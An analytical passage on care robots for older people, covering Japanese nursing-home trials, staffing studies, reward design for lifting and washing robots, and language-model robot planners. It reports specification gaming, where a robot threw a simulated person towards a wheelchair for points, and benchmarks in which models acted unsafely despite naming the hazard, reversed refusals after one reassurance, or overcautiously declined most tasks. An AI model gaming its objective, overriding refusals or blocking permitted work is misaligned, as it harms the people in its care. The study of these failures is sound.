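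This is plausible, but the study did not measure helplessness or what people did for themselves outside the shower. The weekly trips could mean only that they like the machine. The dependency-support script that Baltes and Wahl described could also explain why people do less for themselves, and it would need a different remedy. A woman who has learned that nothing she does matters may benefit from a button that works. But if she has learned that waiting for help brings her company, a private shower could leave her lonelier, and staff would need to talk to her while she does things for herself.

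### Three robots in a Japanese nursing home

The anthropologist James Wright did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020, with engineers who developed care robots and with staff who were supposed to use them. Allison's review of Wright's 2023 book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, describes six-week trials of three robots at a nursing home that Wright calls Sakura. Hug lifted people, Paro was a robotic seal that responded to touch and sound, and Pepper was a humanoid that helped with recreation.

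Sakura's staff needed help with lifting. According to Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, a resident who could not get up alone needed eight lifts a day. Allison mentions 400 lifts a day, which would be about right for a home with 50 such residents. Both report high rates of back trouble among staff. Marshall writes that 86% complained of back pain, while Allison writes that lifting caused back problems in 58%.

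Sakura's director nevertheless decided that none of the robots saved enough labour. One problem with Hug, according to Hundt (2024) in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, was that a care worker had to bring the machine to the person before using it. Suppose that two workers can lift someone by hand in one minute, while one worker needs five minutes to fetch Hug, position it and use it. Each lift then takes five minutes of staff time instead of two. At 400 lifts a day, the home would need another 20 hours of work daily.

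Hug might still be worth some of those extra hours if it prevented enough back injuries. Neither review reports how many injuries occurred with and without Hug, and a six-week trial would probably have been too short to show a difference.

Staff also objected to Hug on moral grounds. They joked and gossiped with residents during transfers, and they valued the slowness and personal touch of the work. Some felt that the machine disrespected the residents and the workers' skill. Care workers' pride in their work matters, but it doesn't show how residents felt. According to Allison, some residents did not mind the robots or welcomed them, particularly Paro.

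The problem with Pepper was that staff had to join in. Years later, a Gulf Today columnist saw a Pepper lead an exercise class while its human handler did the same movements beside it (*AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not*, 2026). A doll-sized robot has worked better at a Tokyo facility described by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. It helps one care worker entertain residents with songs and stretches while the other staff do more urgent work. The company that runs the facility is keen on technology but has still made only limited use of robots.

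At the time of Wright's research, only about a tenth of Japanese care facilities had introduced any care robot, and Marshall adds that fewer than half of the care staff in those facilities found them useful. Monitoring devices have since spread to about half of residential services, and few buyers have stopped using them. Wright's pessimism therefore seems unwarranted for bed sensors, but it still fits lifting machines, which nearly a fifth of buyers no longer use.

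### Bodies and rooms that do not fit

Sakura's staff also found that Hug did not accommodate differences between people's bodies well enough. Similar problems occurred with every device in the Danish and Swedish studies.

| Device | What did not fit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robot bathtub | Some people were too wide for the couch | They could not use it |
| Wash-and-dry toilet | The seat squeezed heavy people's buttocks together, and very thin people left gaps | The water missed the skin or ran up the person's back |
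| Wash-and-dry toilet | Sitting through the drying was painful for some people | They still needed paper |
| Robotic shower | The footrest obstructed some people moving from a wheelchair, and weak hands could not hold the button down | They still needed staff |
| Hug | The machine was too big for some rooms and corridors | It blocked the way for everyone |

Better engineering could fix some of these faults, such as the button. Others are harder to fix because the device requires abilities that its intended users lack. A wash-and-dry toilet works best if the person can shift a little to meet the jet of water, but people who cannot wipe themselves often cannot do this either. The toilet mainly suits people who can sit steadily and adjust their position but cannot reach behind themselves.

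A fault of this kind also harms dignity. A woman who is too wide for the bathtub finds out while she is undressed and staff are trying to push her in. Homes could avoid this by measuring her first and letting her try the couch with her clothes on. Before buying a machine, they could also push it empty from its cupboard to the bathroom at the busiest time of the morning.

### Mrs Ito and the robotic seal

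Hundt admires Wright's book but thinks it pays too little attention to the residents' own point of view. The example is Ito, a resident with dementia who loved animals and became very attached to Paro, a robot seal. She wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she talked less to other people. Some staff thought Paro was good for her. Others worried that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw into her own world.

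Hundt suggests other explanations, such as that the common room was too loud or too bright for Ito and Paro gave her a polite excuse to leave. She may also have been lonely among people who treated her as strange. Hundt also suggests that some care home residents are autistic but were never diagnosed, and that a strong interest or time alone might help them stay calm. If something like this was true of Ito, taking Paro away and making her socialise would have caused her stress and removed something that relieved it.

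There is no evidence that Ito was autistic, and Hundt says these suggestions may not apply to any particular resident, but the criticism does not depend on them. Ito's carers treated talking more as healthy and talking less as a symptom, and a resident who prefers Paro to the dining room may disagree. The carers could have asked Ito, or turned off the television and offered her a quiet table with one other person. If she still took Paro to her room, that would be some evidence that she wanted to be alone with it.

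Hundt also does not conclude that every home should buy a Paro. It is expensive, adds to staff workload and raises worries about infection, and some people look down on adults who use it. Hundt argues that nobody should deploy robots without strong evidence, and that researchers should compare them with non-robotic alternatives. For Ito, the obvious alternative would have been a visit from a real animal.

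Hundt's complaint applies beyond Sakura. Across the Danish and Swedish studies, researchers formally interviewed only seven older people who had used the device being studied, two about the bathtub and five about the shower. All seven could hold a conversation. In the toilet study, researchers observed people with dementia using the machine, which is better than leaving them out, but observers can misread a smile or a silence.

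### Staffing and care quality in hundreds of homes

Results from a single home may reflect an unusual director or narrow corridors. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) covers 857 Japanese nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. Of these, 26% had at least one robot. A simple comparison of homes with and without robots shows little except that larger homes were more likely to buy them.

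| | Homes with robots | Homes without robots |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of care workers | 47.7 | 40.4 |
| Care workers per resident | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Care workers joining or leaving in a year, as a share of the total | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Homes that call staff retention a problem | 30.7% | 32.7% |

Only the difference in the number of care workers is too large to put down to chance. But a simple comparison could hide a real effect, for example if homes tend to buy robots because they are losing staff. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a home gets a robot but should not otherwise affect its staffing.

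Their instrument was the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise, divided by its number of nursing homes. The subsidies typically covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen per robot. The analysis has two stages:

1. Estimate how much the planned subsidies raised the chance that a home had a robot. One more planned robot per home went with a rise of about 43 percentage points.
2. Estimate how staffing varied with the part of robot adoption that the subsidies predict, after allowing for the home's size, its residents' needs, its management and the local labour market.

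*Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, an account from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford centre where Eggleston works, reports that adopting robots led to 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and about 26% more staff overall. Homes also had less trouble keeping staff. All the growth was in non-regular jobs, which are often part-time.

These effects are surprisingly large. The average home had 42 care workers, so 28% is about 12 people, which is a lot to hire because of bed sensors. The method can produce such a figure from a small difference in staffing. The average prefecture plan was 0.21 robots per home, which raises the chance of having one by about nine percentage points (0.21 × 43). If a robot increases the number of care workers by 28%, the average plan should increase it by only about 2.5% (0.09 × 28). So if homes in the more generous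 prefectures had slightly more staff for some other reason, that would appear in the results as a large effect of robots.

Eggleston and colleagues checked for a hidden cause and found that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had introduced subsidies, which suggests that they differed mainly in timing. This makes a hidden cause less likely but cannot rule one out. The survey also counted workers without recording their hours, so twelve people who each work one day a week would count as twelve workers, although they would add only about two and a half full-time jobs.

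The study has little bearing on intimate care, because only about 25 of the homes (2.9%) had a bathing robot and about 4 (0.5%) had a toileting robot. Most of the robots were monitors or lifting aids. In an earlier version, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also found that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses. They interpreted this as a sign that the work had become less of a burden, though the nurses may not have seen a pay cut that way.

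A second project, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), followed homes over time, using surveys from early 2020 and 2022 on what each type of robot did and how good the care was. The team's summary for the Cato Institute reports a much smaller staffing effect. Doubling the 2020 average of 7.7 monitoring robots per home was associated with about 3% more caregivers, or 1.2 more people, which is more plausible than 12.

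More importantly for care recipients, homes that adopted more robots, especially monitors, used fewer restraints and had fewer pressure sores. Monitoring could plausibly explain both. If a sensor alerts staff when a resident is getting up, they have less reason to keep her in bed with rails or a belt, and a person who moves more is less likely to get sores. Lee and colleagues also found that care workers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. These results are the best evidence so far that robots can improve care across many homes.

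These findings are associations, so they do not show that the devices caused the changes. A good new manager might buy sensors, persuade staff to stay and forbid restraints in the same year, and the pandemic disrupted every home between the two surveys. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a think tank's summary, implies causation when it says that all the outcomes "were positively affected". Fewer restraints also do not necessarily mean more freedom. If an alarm brings a care worker who sends a resident straight back to bed, the home records no belt restraint, but the resident still cannot get up.

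Robots that help residents to move about were associated with more falls. The robots could have a serious fault, or residents could be falling more because they walk more. A woman who walks for ten minutes a week and falls once a year has about one fall every nine hours of walking. If a robot helps her to walk for an hour a week and she falls twice a year, she has one every 26 hours. Each hour of walking is safer, but she has twice as many chances to break a hip. To judge whether the extra walking justifies the extra falls, a home would have to record how much she walks and ask whether she thinks it is worth the risk.

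In Engineers Ireland's *Study using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention*, Lee said that robots were associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced staff and less demand for experienced staff. This matters for toileting because a new worker with a bed sensor will know that a resident is getting up, but may not know that she plucks at her trousers when she needs the toilet. Even if a home ends up with more staff, it could have less of the knowledge that keeps residents from soiling themselves.

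### Minutes saved

The maker of a toileting robot launched in China in November 2026, and tried in Hangzhou, says it saves about 138 minutes of care time a day. A home should find out how the company calculated this figure before planning a rota around it. For one person who uses the toilet six times a day, it would mean saving 23 minutes per visit, which seems high for an ordinary visit, though perhaps not for changing someone who has soiled the bed. Spread over ten people, it would be less than 14 minutes each a day.

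The calculation also needs to include the work the robot creates. Care workers may have to position the person, attach the machine, clean it, deal with leaks and check their skin. In the Suzhou nursing home that Li described, staff went back to doing the job themselves after a similar robot rubbed people's skin. A company that timed only the minutes its robot was running would miss most of this work.

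Even when a device saves time, that time can be hard to use. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) notes that a robot that saves a nurse a trip for supplies does not necessarily give the nurse a continuous stretch of time for other care. The same is true of toileting. If the 138 minutes consist of 23 gaps of six minutes, many of them at night, staff could answer bells more quickly but could not take a resident for an hour's walk.

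### What a trial could measure

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) proposes that every trial in aged care record the same basic measures. These include accidents and near misses, false alarms per resident per day, changes in staff workload, and recovery time after a fault. They also include how often people mute the device, pause it or opt out, and how much they still use it weeks later.

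A count of weekly use would have shown the managers of the 60-apartment Danish centre that most of their expensive toilets were being used as ordinary ones. Pauses are harder to interpret. If nobody ever pauses a washing robot, people may be content, or they may be unable to reach the button, as in the bathtub. Staff should also note when a resident stiffens, cries out or pulls away, and compare this with how she reacts when a person washes her.

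Measures of workload should include everyone's time from when a care worker goes to fetch the machine until it is clean and put away. They should also include the time relatives or night workers spend on whatever the robot leaves undone. Otherwise a home can make a device look efficient by shifting work to people whose time it doesn't measure.

The simplest test of preference is to keep the old way of washing available and see what people choose after trying both several times. A home could offer someone with dementia a sponge and the shower chair on different mornings and watch which one she moves towards. The comparison is fair only if both are equally easy to get. If a woman must wait an hour for a care worker but can use the robot at once, choosing the robot doesn't show that she prefers it.

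## Turning care values into robot objectives

The Danish bathtub and the lifting machine at Sakura did only what their operators made them do. A robot that learns finds its own way to get a high score during training, so it can learn to neglect anything its designers leave out of that score.

### Thrown towards a wheelchair

In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained AIREC, a humanoid robot at Waseda University in Tokyo, to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. They used reinforcement learning (scored trial and error) in a simulation, where the person was a jointed figure 155 cm tall. With 2,048 copies of the scene running at once, AIREC became competent in about an hour.

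For comparison, the researchers also trained a robot with a simpler, more common kind of score. It earned points for bringing its hands close to the figure and for bringing the figure close to the wheelchair. They trained it five times with the wheelchair some distance away and an obstacle in between. Only one of the five resulting robots succeeded. Of the others, one carried the figure upside down by the ankles, two threw it into the air, and one flipped it through a full circle on the way.

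The robot earned points for throwing the person towards the wheelchair because this brought them closer to it. This is a clear case of specification gaming, since the designers wanted the person to stay in the robot's arms but did not include that in the score.

Miller and colleagues made three changes. The first, Sparse Interaction Edges, draws imaginary lines between eight points on the robot and five on the person (the shoulders, thighs and waist). The robot receives each line's length as an input and gets more reward as the lines get shorter. A line of length *d* gives a reward of 1 − tanh(*d*/*k*), where tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The designers choose *k* so that the reward at the starting distance is 0.05. If an arm starts 60 cm away, the reward for its line is 0.28 at 30 cm, 0.70 at 10 cm and 1 on contact. This encourages the robot to put both arms around the person instead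 of grabbing an ankle. They chose the pairs of points to make the lift more comfortable, but none is on the head.

Interaction Gated Transport deals with the throwing. It multiplies the points for moving the person by a number between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^((*d* − 0.3)/*k*))

Here *d* is the greatest distance, in metres, from the robot's hands and forearms to the person, and *k* sets how sharply the gate closes. With an illustrative *k* of 0.05, the gate is 0.98 at 10 cm, 0.5 at 30 cm and 0.02 at half a metre. Because the gate multiplies the reward, once the figure leaves the robot's arms, its flight adds almost nothing. With a fixed penalty instead, the reward for a long enough throw might have outweighed the penalty.

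The third change, the Hinted Object Path, gives the robot a rough route for moving the person's body around obstacles. The robot earns points for passing within 25 cm of each of 100 waypoints in order. AIREC followed the whole route early in training, but later drifted from it as it found its own movements.

With all three changes, the robot carried the figure in nearly the same way every time. But these terms made up only about 5–10% of the total score, and Miller and colleagues stress that they are hints the robot may abandon. That freedom is useful in another of their tests, putting a ball in a box. When the robot is carrying a person, designers would want at least some of the hints to be constraints.

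### Smaller loopholes

The robot also learned to hurry because hurrying raised its score. At first, it received points for accurate placement at every step when the figure was near its goal. For example, in a 300-step attempt, a robot that lowers the figure carefully might arrive at step 200 and receive 0.9 points for each of the remaining 100 steps, for a total of 90. A robot that rushes might arrive at step 100, place the figure badly, and receive 0.6 points for each of the remaining 200 steps, for a total of 120. Miller and colleagues changed the score to reward only improvement in placement, so that the total depends on where the figure ends up and not on how long it has been there.

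Another loophole was that the simulated wheelchair could not move. The robot learned to push hard against it, which would have tipped over a real one. The researchers stopped this by making the simulated chair slightly bulkier than the real one, so the robot kept clear of it.

These faults were easy to notice because they looked wrong on a screen, but a painful grip might look fine. The score does not include how hard the robot presses on the person, so a bruising hold can score the same as a gentle one.

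A pressure target alone would not be enough. Lakshmipathy and colleagues had their washing robot match the total pressure clinicians had used. Friction sometimes curled the robot's fingers so that the hand could not reach the target pressure however hard it pushed, and the controller could then drive the arm further into the mannequin. The researchers added a time limit, after which the robot stops pursuing the target.

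### The mannequin and the random pushes

For the physical test, AIREC replayed movements from the simulation at a third of the original speed. It lifted a 15 kg plastic mannequin from a hospital bed, turned, and set it down in a wheelchair without human help. The researchers had loosely wrapped the mannequin's wrists and knees together. Some attempts failed, even though the robot replayed the same movements each time. It did not react to anything, apart from emergency stops for overload or loss of balance.

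The test shows that a real robot can carry out the movements it learned, but not that it could safely lift a person. Miller and colleagues estimate that holding a 50 kg person would take about 375 newton-metres of torque at each shoulder, but AIREC's motors are rated for 220. They also point out that this kind of neural network has no guarantee against unsafe actions, and they consider touch sensors all over the robot's body essential.

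People with motor impairments may have spasms or tremors, so Miller and colleagues trained another version of the robot with random pushes to the figure's chest. The pushes came about three times a second, with a force of 300 to 500 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 to 50 kg. Although no part of the score rewarded tightness, this robot learned a tighter hold, with one hand over the figure's shoulder and the figure's body pulled against its own.

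A person may also push because they do not want to be lifted. Miller and colleagues did not test this, but in their simulation a struggle and a spasm would both be forces on the chest, and the robot had no information about the person's voice or face. Training a robot to handle spasms could therefore also train it to restrain someone who is trying to get free.

Letting go would be no better, since a woman who struggles a metre above the floor could break a hip if dropped. The robot should keep hold of her, stop, and lower her back onto the bed. It would lose points for this under the present score because it moves her away from the wheelchair. Designers could include simulated people who push steadily away from the robot, and reward it for putting them down gently. Real people would be harder to classify, but mistaking a spasm for a refusal would only delay the transfer by a few minutes.

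### Points for reducing resistance

Training can also directly reward a system for reducing a person's resistance. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a language model to talk with people who have dementia about tasks such as taking medicine, walking and eating. A second language model played the person with dementia during training. After each turn, fixed rules rated the simulated person's distress and resistance from 0 to 3, and the caregiver model received a reward when either rating fell. A third model judged whole conversations on whether the task had advanced, whether the caregiver model was respectful, and how the simulated person seemed at the end.

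Parts of this design are good. The turn-by-turn points depend on the change in how upset the person is, so the caregiver model is not penalized for meeting someone who is already upset. The judge deducts points for elderspeak. Safety violations, including coercion as the person becomes more upset, trigger a veto that replaces all the points a conversation has earned with a fixed penalty.

A fall in resistance from 3 to 0 earns the same turn points whether the woman felt reassured, gave up or believed a lie. The model's instructions offer it ten strategies, including "therapeutic fibbing". The veto may also miss coercion of someone who goes quiet instead of getting more upset. Song and colleagues intend the system as a practice partner for student carers, so it would not press real residents to take their tablets. But students could still learn from it that a good conversation ends with the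 resident agreeing. The scoring could give as much credit for accepting a refusal and arranging with the resident when to come back as for getting a yes.

### From RABBIT to PrioriTouch

People differ in where and how firmly they like to be touched, which is a problem for washing robots. *RABBIT* (Madan, Valdez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to allow for this, a bed-bath robot from Cornell University that washes, rinses and dries a person's forearm with sponges mounted on springs. An ordinary camera and a thermal one help it distinguish dry, soapy and wet skin.

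Water shows up on a thermal camera when it is cooler or warmer than the skin. The researchers used water at about 20°C for most of the training pictures, which would feel cold in a bath. Water close to skin temperature would presumably be harder for the robot to detect, so the water temperatures that work best for its sensors may be uncomfortable for the person.

Twelve people tried RABBIT. Eleven had no mobility limitations and averaged 24 years old, and the other was a 45-year-old with multiple sclerosis. They rated its comfort 4.83 out of 5 on average. The participant with multiple sclerosis was bothered most by soap and water left underneath the arm, where the robot didn't reach. RABBIT set its force only once, before the wash began. Its designers recognised that people may change their minds during a bath and called for robots that can adapt when they do.

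PrioriTouch, from the same laboratory, does this. Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *PrioriTouch*, start from the fact that a robot reaching across someone in bed touches her in several places at once. While the sponge wipes her upper arm, the robot's forearm may be resting on her stomach and pressing against her shoulder. The system works like this:

1. It receives a path for the sponge, which at present a person creates by steering the arm remotely. The path objective is to keep the sponge close to that path.
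2. Each part of the body that the robot touches has a force objective, which is to stay below the comfort threshold, the greatest contact force the person accepts there. A force of 12 newtons (N) against a threshold of 10 N counts as an excess of 2 N, and anything below 10 N counts as zero.
3. The system ranks these objectives strictly. A lower-ranked objective can affect the arm's movement only in ways that do not disturb the higher ones.
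4. The person says when something is wrong. "My stomach hurts a bit" becomes an instruction to reduce the force on the abdomen slightly.
5. The arm retreats to a safe position. The system then tries out new rankings on a simulated copy of the robot and the person until it finds one that fits what she said.
6. The arm comes back and carries on with the new ranking.

Relearning in simulation spares the person a lot of trial and error. Seven parts of the body can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and moving one up the list can increase the force on another. The algorithm fills the list one place at a time, favouring choices that have worked well or that it has little data on.

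Each round of relearning took about 52 seconds on average, falling to about 30 as the system's estimates improved. That is a long time to lie wet on a bed, so the robot or a care worker should cover the person before the simulation starts.

Strict ranking is a crude way to choose between a pad and a commode, but it works better for force limits, because the robot can usually stay within a limit and still do the job. It protects the person only if the limits rank above following the path. Otherwise, the robot could press too hard to finish its stroke.

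### Why the formula protects the groin and leaves it dirty

PrioriTouch needs starting thresholds before the person has said anything. It calculates them with a formula:

*f*max(*b*) = 0.7 × *f*pain(*b*) × *S*r

Here *f*pain(*b*) is a published limit for the force at which contact hurts on body part *b*, and 0.7 is a safety margin. *S*r is the number of times survey participants chose that part as acceptable to touch, divided by the number for the most-chosen part. The table uses an illustrative pain limit of 100 N.

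| *S*r | Starting threshold | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 N | Firm support |
| 0.5 | 35 N | Moderate pressure |
| 0.05 | 3.5 N | A light touch, like the weight of 350 g |
| 0 | 0 N | Nothing, since any touch exceeds it |

The survey had 98 participants, aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. They looked at a sketch of a soft, human-shaped home robot and marked, on a body diagram with 37 regions, where it could touch them. They chose the arms and hands most often and hardly ever chose the buttocks or genitals.

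The formula therefore gives the groin a very low threshold, which protects people from a robot that leans on them there by accident. But the groin is one of the places that most needs washing, especially after incontinence. At 3.5 N, a robot might wipe away urine but not dried faeces. At 0 N, any contact with the skin would break the limit. Ranking that limit above the path would leave the groin dirty, while the reverse would make the robot break the limit at every stroke.

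The underlying fault is that *S*r turns the share of people who would allow a touch into a force for one person. Suppose 60 people accept touch on the forearm and three accept it on the groin, so that *S*r is 0.05. A force of 3.5 N could be too little for the three, who may want a proper wash there, and is too much for everyone else, who want no touch there at all.

It would be better for a bathing robot to handle permission separately from pressure. The robot would first ask the person whether it may wash their groin. If they say no, the force threshold is zero. If they say yes, the threshold should depend on how tender their skin is, not on what other people chose in a survey. PrioriTouch already lets people ask for more force if the washing is too light, as well as for less.

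A force limit also does not account for contact area. A force of 35 N spread across 50 square centimetres of padded arm exerts one-fiftieth of the pressure of the same force through one square centimetre at an edge. The system also compares each threshold with only the strongest single contact, so two contacts of 30 N on the same thigh would be allowed under a 35 N limit.

Eight people without visible mobility limitations then tried PrioriTouch in bed, with ground coffee on their skin to simulate dirt. Seven preferred it to a simpler system that reordered its priorities whenever a force went over the limit. If people were equally likely to prefer either system, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

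Comfort averaged 4.82 out of 5 with PrioriTouch and 4.65 with the simpler system, while perceived safety averaged 4.65 and 4.59. Task performance differed more, at 3.06 and 2.53, so people may have preferred PrioriTouch mainly because it cleaned better. PrioriTouch washed only arms and legs, so the trial did not test the low thresholds where they matter most.

### Language models as planners

A force limit controls how a robot touches someone but doesn't determine what it does next. Developers increasingly use a large language model for that. The model takes an instruction and a description or picture of the room, then picks from a list of skills such as "go to the bed" or "pick up the cup".

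Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked four chatbots available in December 2023 whether various tasks were acceptable for a robot. The only harmful task all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids without permission. Two also accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes, although all four rejected "sexual predation" when the task was called that.

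The researchers ran each prompt once, no robot acted on the answers, and the chatbots they tested are long out of date. But the mobility-aid example is still a useful test for care robots. Moving a walking frame aside so that nobody trips over it is ordinary tidying, but if the robot leaves it where its owner can't reach it, she can't get up, and the robot has restrained her.

A later study, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), used a setting closer to care. It gave 72 language models control of a simulated robot in a patient's room and 270 harmful instructions, such as pushing a patient out of bed or showing medical records on the television. On average, the models' responses violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases, with a range of 6.3% to 98.1% across models. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and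 72.8% for open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Newer models did better, but extra training on medical text made no significant difference, so a care home can't assume that a "medical" model is safer.

Nakao and Takemoto also tried reminding the 17 worst models to behave responsibly. The models' average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and one began to refuse nearly every harmless request too.

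Those instructions were plainly harmful, but in a care home, someone is more likely to give a robot a reasonable instruction that the situation makes dangerous. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests six current models on such instructions in eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks. In one, someone asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board when the only free surface is a child's toy box. The models gave unsafe responses in 14% of trials when they only had to say what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm.

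The rise came from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. Across all the settings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%, and OpenAI's two models stayed at or below 10%. A developer who had tested DeepSeek's model only in conversation would have thought it about as safe as OpenAI's.

In 73% of the unsafe trials, the models identified the hazard before acting. DeepSeek's model stated that mixing two bottles would release chlorine gas, mixed them, and cited its instructions as the reason. A care robot could similarly recognize that a woman has refused a bath, bathe her anyway, and report the refusal.

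When the operator pushed back, models that had declined reversed their decision in about 10% of trials in chat and 22% when controlling a robot. Three-quarters of these reversals followed the first reassurance, which added no information about the hazard. In a care home, the reassurance might be "Don't worry, she always says that." Alt suggests that operators should have to acknowledge the specific hazard to override a model. A care worker would then at least have to say that the woman is refusing before telling the robot to continue.

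A robot that refused every task would also be unsafe in care, because it may leave someone stuck on the toilet. The next table shows what the models did when they controlled a robot step by step and a safe way to do the task was available.

| Model | Acted unsafely | Took the safe way | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66% | 23% | 11% |
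| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3% | 53% | 44% |

Good care depends heavily on the kind of alternative in the middle column. When a woman refuses a shower, a care worker can offer her a warm cloth instead of forcing her or walking away. The best model found the safe option about half the time, on tasks simpler than bathing someone.

Alt also left out cases where people are entitled to accept a risk to themselves, so the results don't show how these models would treat someone who wants to walk to the toilet alone. Developers who train models to do well on tests like this could make them overprotective.

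Models that plan better are not necessarily more cautious. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) compared 18 open models. Their success at producing a working plan rose steeply with model size, from 0.4% to 99.3%, while their safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57%. Three proprietary models designed to reason before answering reached 71–81%. However, larger open models refused more of the harmful instructions used by Nakao and Takemoto, so size may help more when the request itself is harmful than when the model has to infer the danger.

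Since the models often identify hazards and act anyway, a separate program should check each action before the robot carries it out, as Alt proposes. In a care home, it could block the robot from moving a walking frame out of its owner's reach, or from starting to undress someone whose last answer was no. Current care robots rarely have a check this strict. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026), a review, found that a common safeguard was an instruction in the model's prompt. Few studies explained how a human should step in when the system was unsure.

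### Silence, comfort and being carried

PrioriTouch learns only when the person speaks. Suppose it bathes two women and presses each past her real limits ten times. One complains eight times, and the robot becomes gentler. The other has advanced dementia and can only groan, so the robot keeps the thresholds it calculated from the survey. With eight complaints logged for the first bath and none for the second, a manager might wrongly conclude that the second went better.

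Madan and colleagues suggest adding cues from cameras and touch sensors. Their trial could provide few examples of these cues because they told participants to keep still. For someone who cannot speak, the robot could start with lower thresholds, and a care worker who knows her could give feedback on her behalf during the first few baths.

A comfortable wash still requires consent. A robot could satisfy every objective in PrioriTouch while washing a woman who had said no, as long as it kept exactly to its path and never exceeded a threshold. The system records feedback as a part of the body and one of four changes in force, so it cannot record "stop" or "not today". A rule for stopping would have to be a constraint that overrides the whole ranking. The volunteers who gave both Cornell robots high comfort ratings had agreed to the wash, and the same forces could feel very different to someone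 who had not.

Sensors can't measure dignity, but a robot could record some of its outward signs, such as how long the person lay uncovered. If these records counted towards the robot's score, it could learn to improve the score without giving better care. For example, a robot that lost points for every minute of bare skin might rush the wash or skip the parts under the towel. Staff would do better to use such records to check the robot's work than to train it.

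Some threats to dignity would not appear in any of these records. When a transfer goes as designed, AIREC carries an adult across the room in its arms, much like the baby in Sharkey's warning. Some people might hate this, while others might prefer it to hanging in a sling. A care worker could find out by showing each person a video of the lift and asking.

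## Whose instructions count, and what law and professional codes require

If a woman watches the video and says she would hate to be carried like that, her answer protects her only if someone enters it in the robot's settings. Other people can usually change those settings, and some may want something different.

At least six parties might give instructions to a washing robot. The table is a proposal for what each could reasonably control and does not describe any existing product.

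| Who | What they could decide | What they should not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Care recipient | Whether, when and how the robot washes her, and who else is there | How the home shares the robot among other people |
| Surrogate | The same things, where she lacks the capacity to decide | Anything she can still decide for herself |
| Other relatives | Nothing directly, though they can tell staff about her habits and history | Her timetable |
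| Care worker | How to carry out the wash, and when to pause or end it | Whether the robot responds to refusals |
| Provider | Which machines to buy, their hours and their staffing | Whether a particular person has a wash |
| Manufacturer | The highest force and water temperature | Whether someone may watch her remotely without her knowledge |

One person can hold several of these roles. A daughter who pays the bills may also be her mother's surrogate for some decisions, so the settings should record which decisions those are, not just label her "family".

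A care robot may use a language model as its planner. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a developer's instructions above a user's and, by default, give no authority to text from other sources, such as documents. In a care home, the "user" would probably be the care worker who gives the robot its task. The ranking might not include the woman being bathed, so the model could treat her "stop" as information from a microphone rather than as an instruction. Developers need to include her in the ranking deliberately.

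### A daily shower the mother doesn't want

Mrs Hall is 82, has mental capacity and lives at home. She showers on Wednesdays and Sundays and washes at the basin on other days. Her daughter has bought her a robotic shower, controls it from an app, and sets it for every morning, which is five more showers a week than Mrs Hall wants.

If the robot obeys the buyer, Mrs Hall's daughter, it will treat Mrs Hall's refusal as an obstacle, which is hard to justify. The daughter can decide how to spend her own money, but paying for a shower doesn't give her the right to have her mother washed against her will, just as paying a hairdresser wouldn't give her the right to have her mother's hair cut.

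If the robot obeys Mrs Hall, she showers twice a week. Her daughter may still know something important, for example that her mother smells of urine without noticing and that friends have stopped visiting. The daughter would then have a good reason to talk to her mother, who might change her mind.

Fixed limits that nobody can change would only partly protect Mrs Hall. If the robot always stops when someone refuses, and no one can switch this off, it will never wash her by force. But her daughter can still schedule seven requests a week, and Mrs Hall will have to send the robot away on five mornings. She therefore needs control over the timetable as well as the wash.

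In England, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult with capacity can make decisions that others think unwise, and a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare takes effect only when the person can no longer decide.

### Twelve minutes per bath

A care home has one bathing robot and four hours each morning to bathe 20 people, so its manager sets a limit of 12 minutes per bath. That limit is plausible, since the gentler baths that Gozalo and colleagues observed averaged under eight minutes. But ten of the residents like to wash their own faces and arms, and they need 18 minutes each.

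If the robot obeys the manager, it has to cut six minutes from each of those ten baths. It could do this by taking over washing that people were doing for themselves, skipping the questions it should ask before undressing them, or stopping before rinsing them.

If the machine follows the instructions of whoever is in the bath, ten baths take 18 minutes each and ten take 12. That is 300 minutes in a morning, an hour more than the home has. If the shorter baths come last, five residents miss theirs. Someone has to share out the machine's time, so the manager has a better claim to direct it than Mrs Hall's daughter has.

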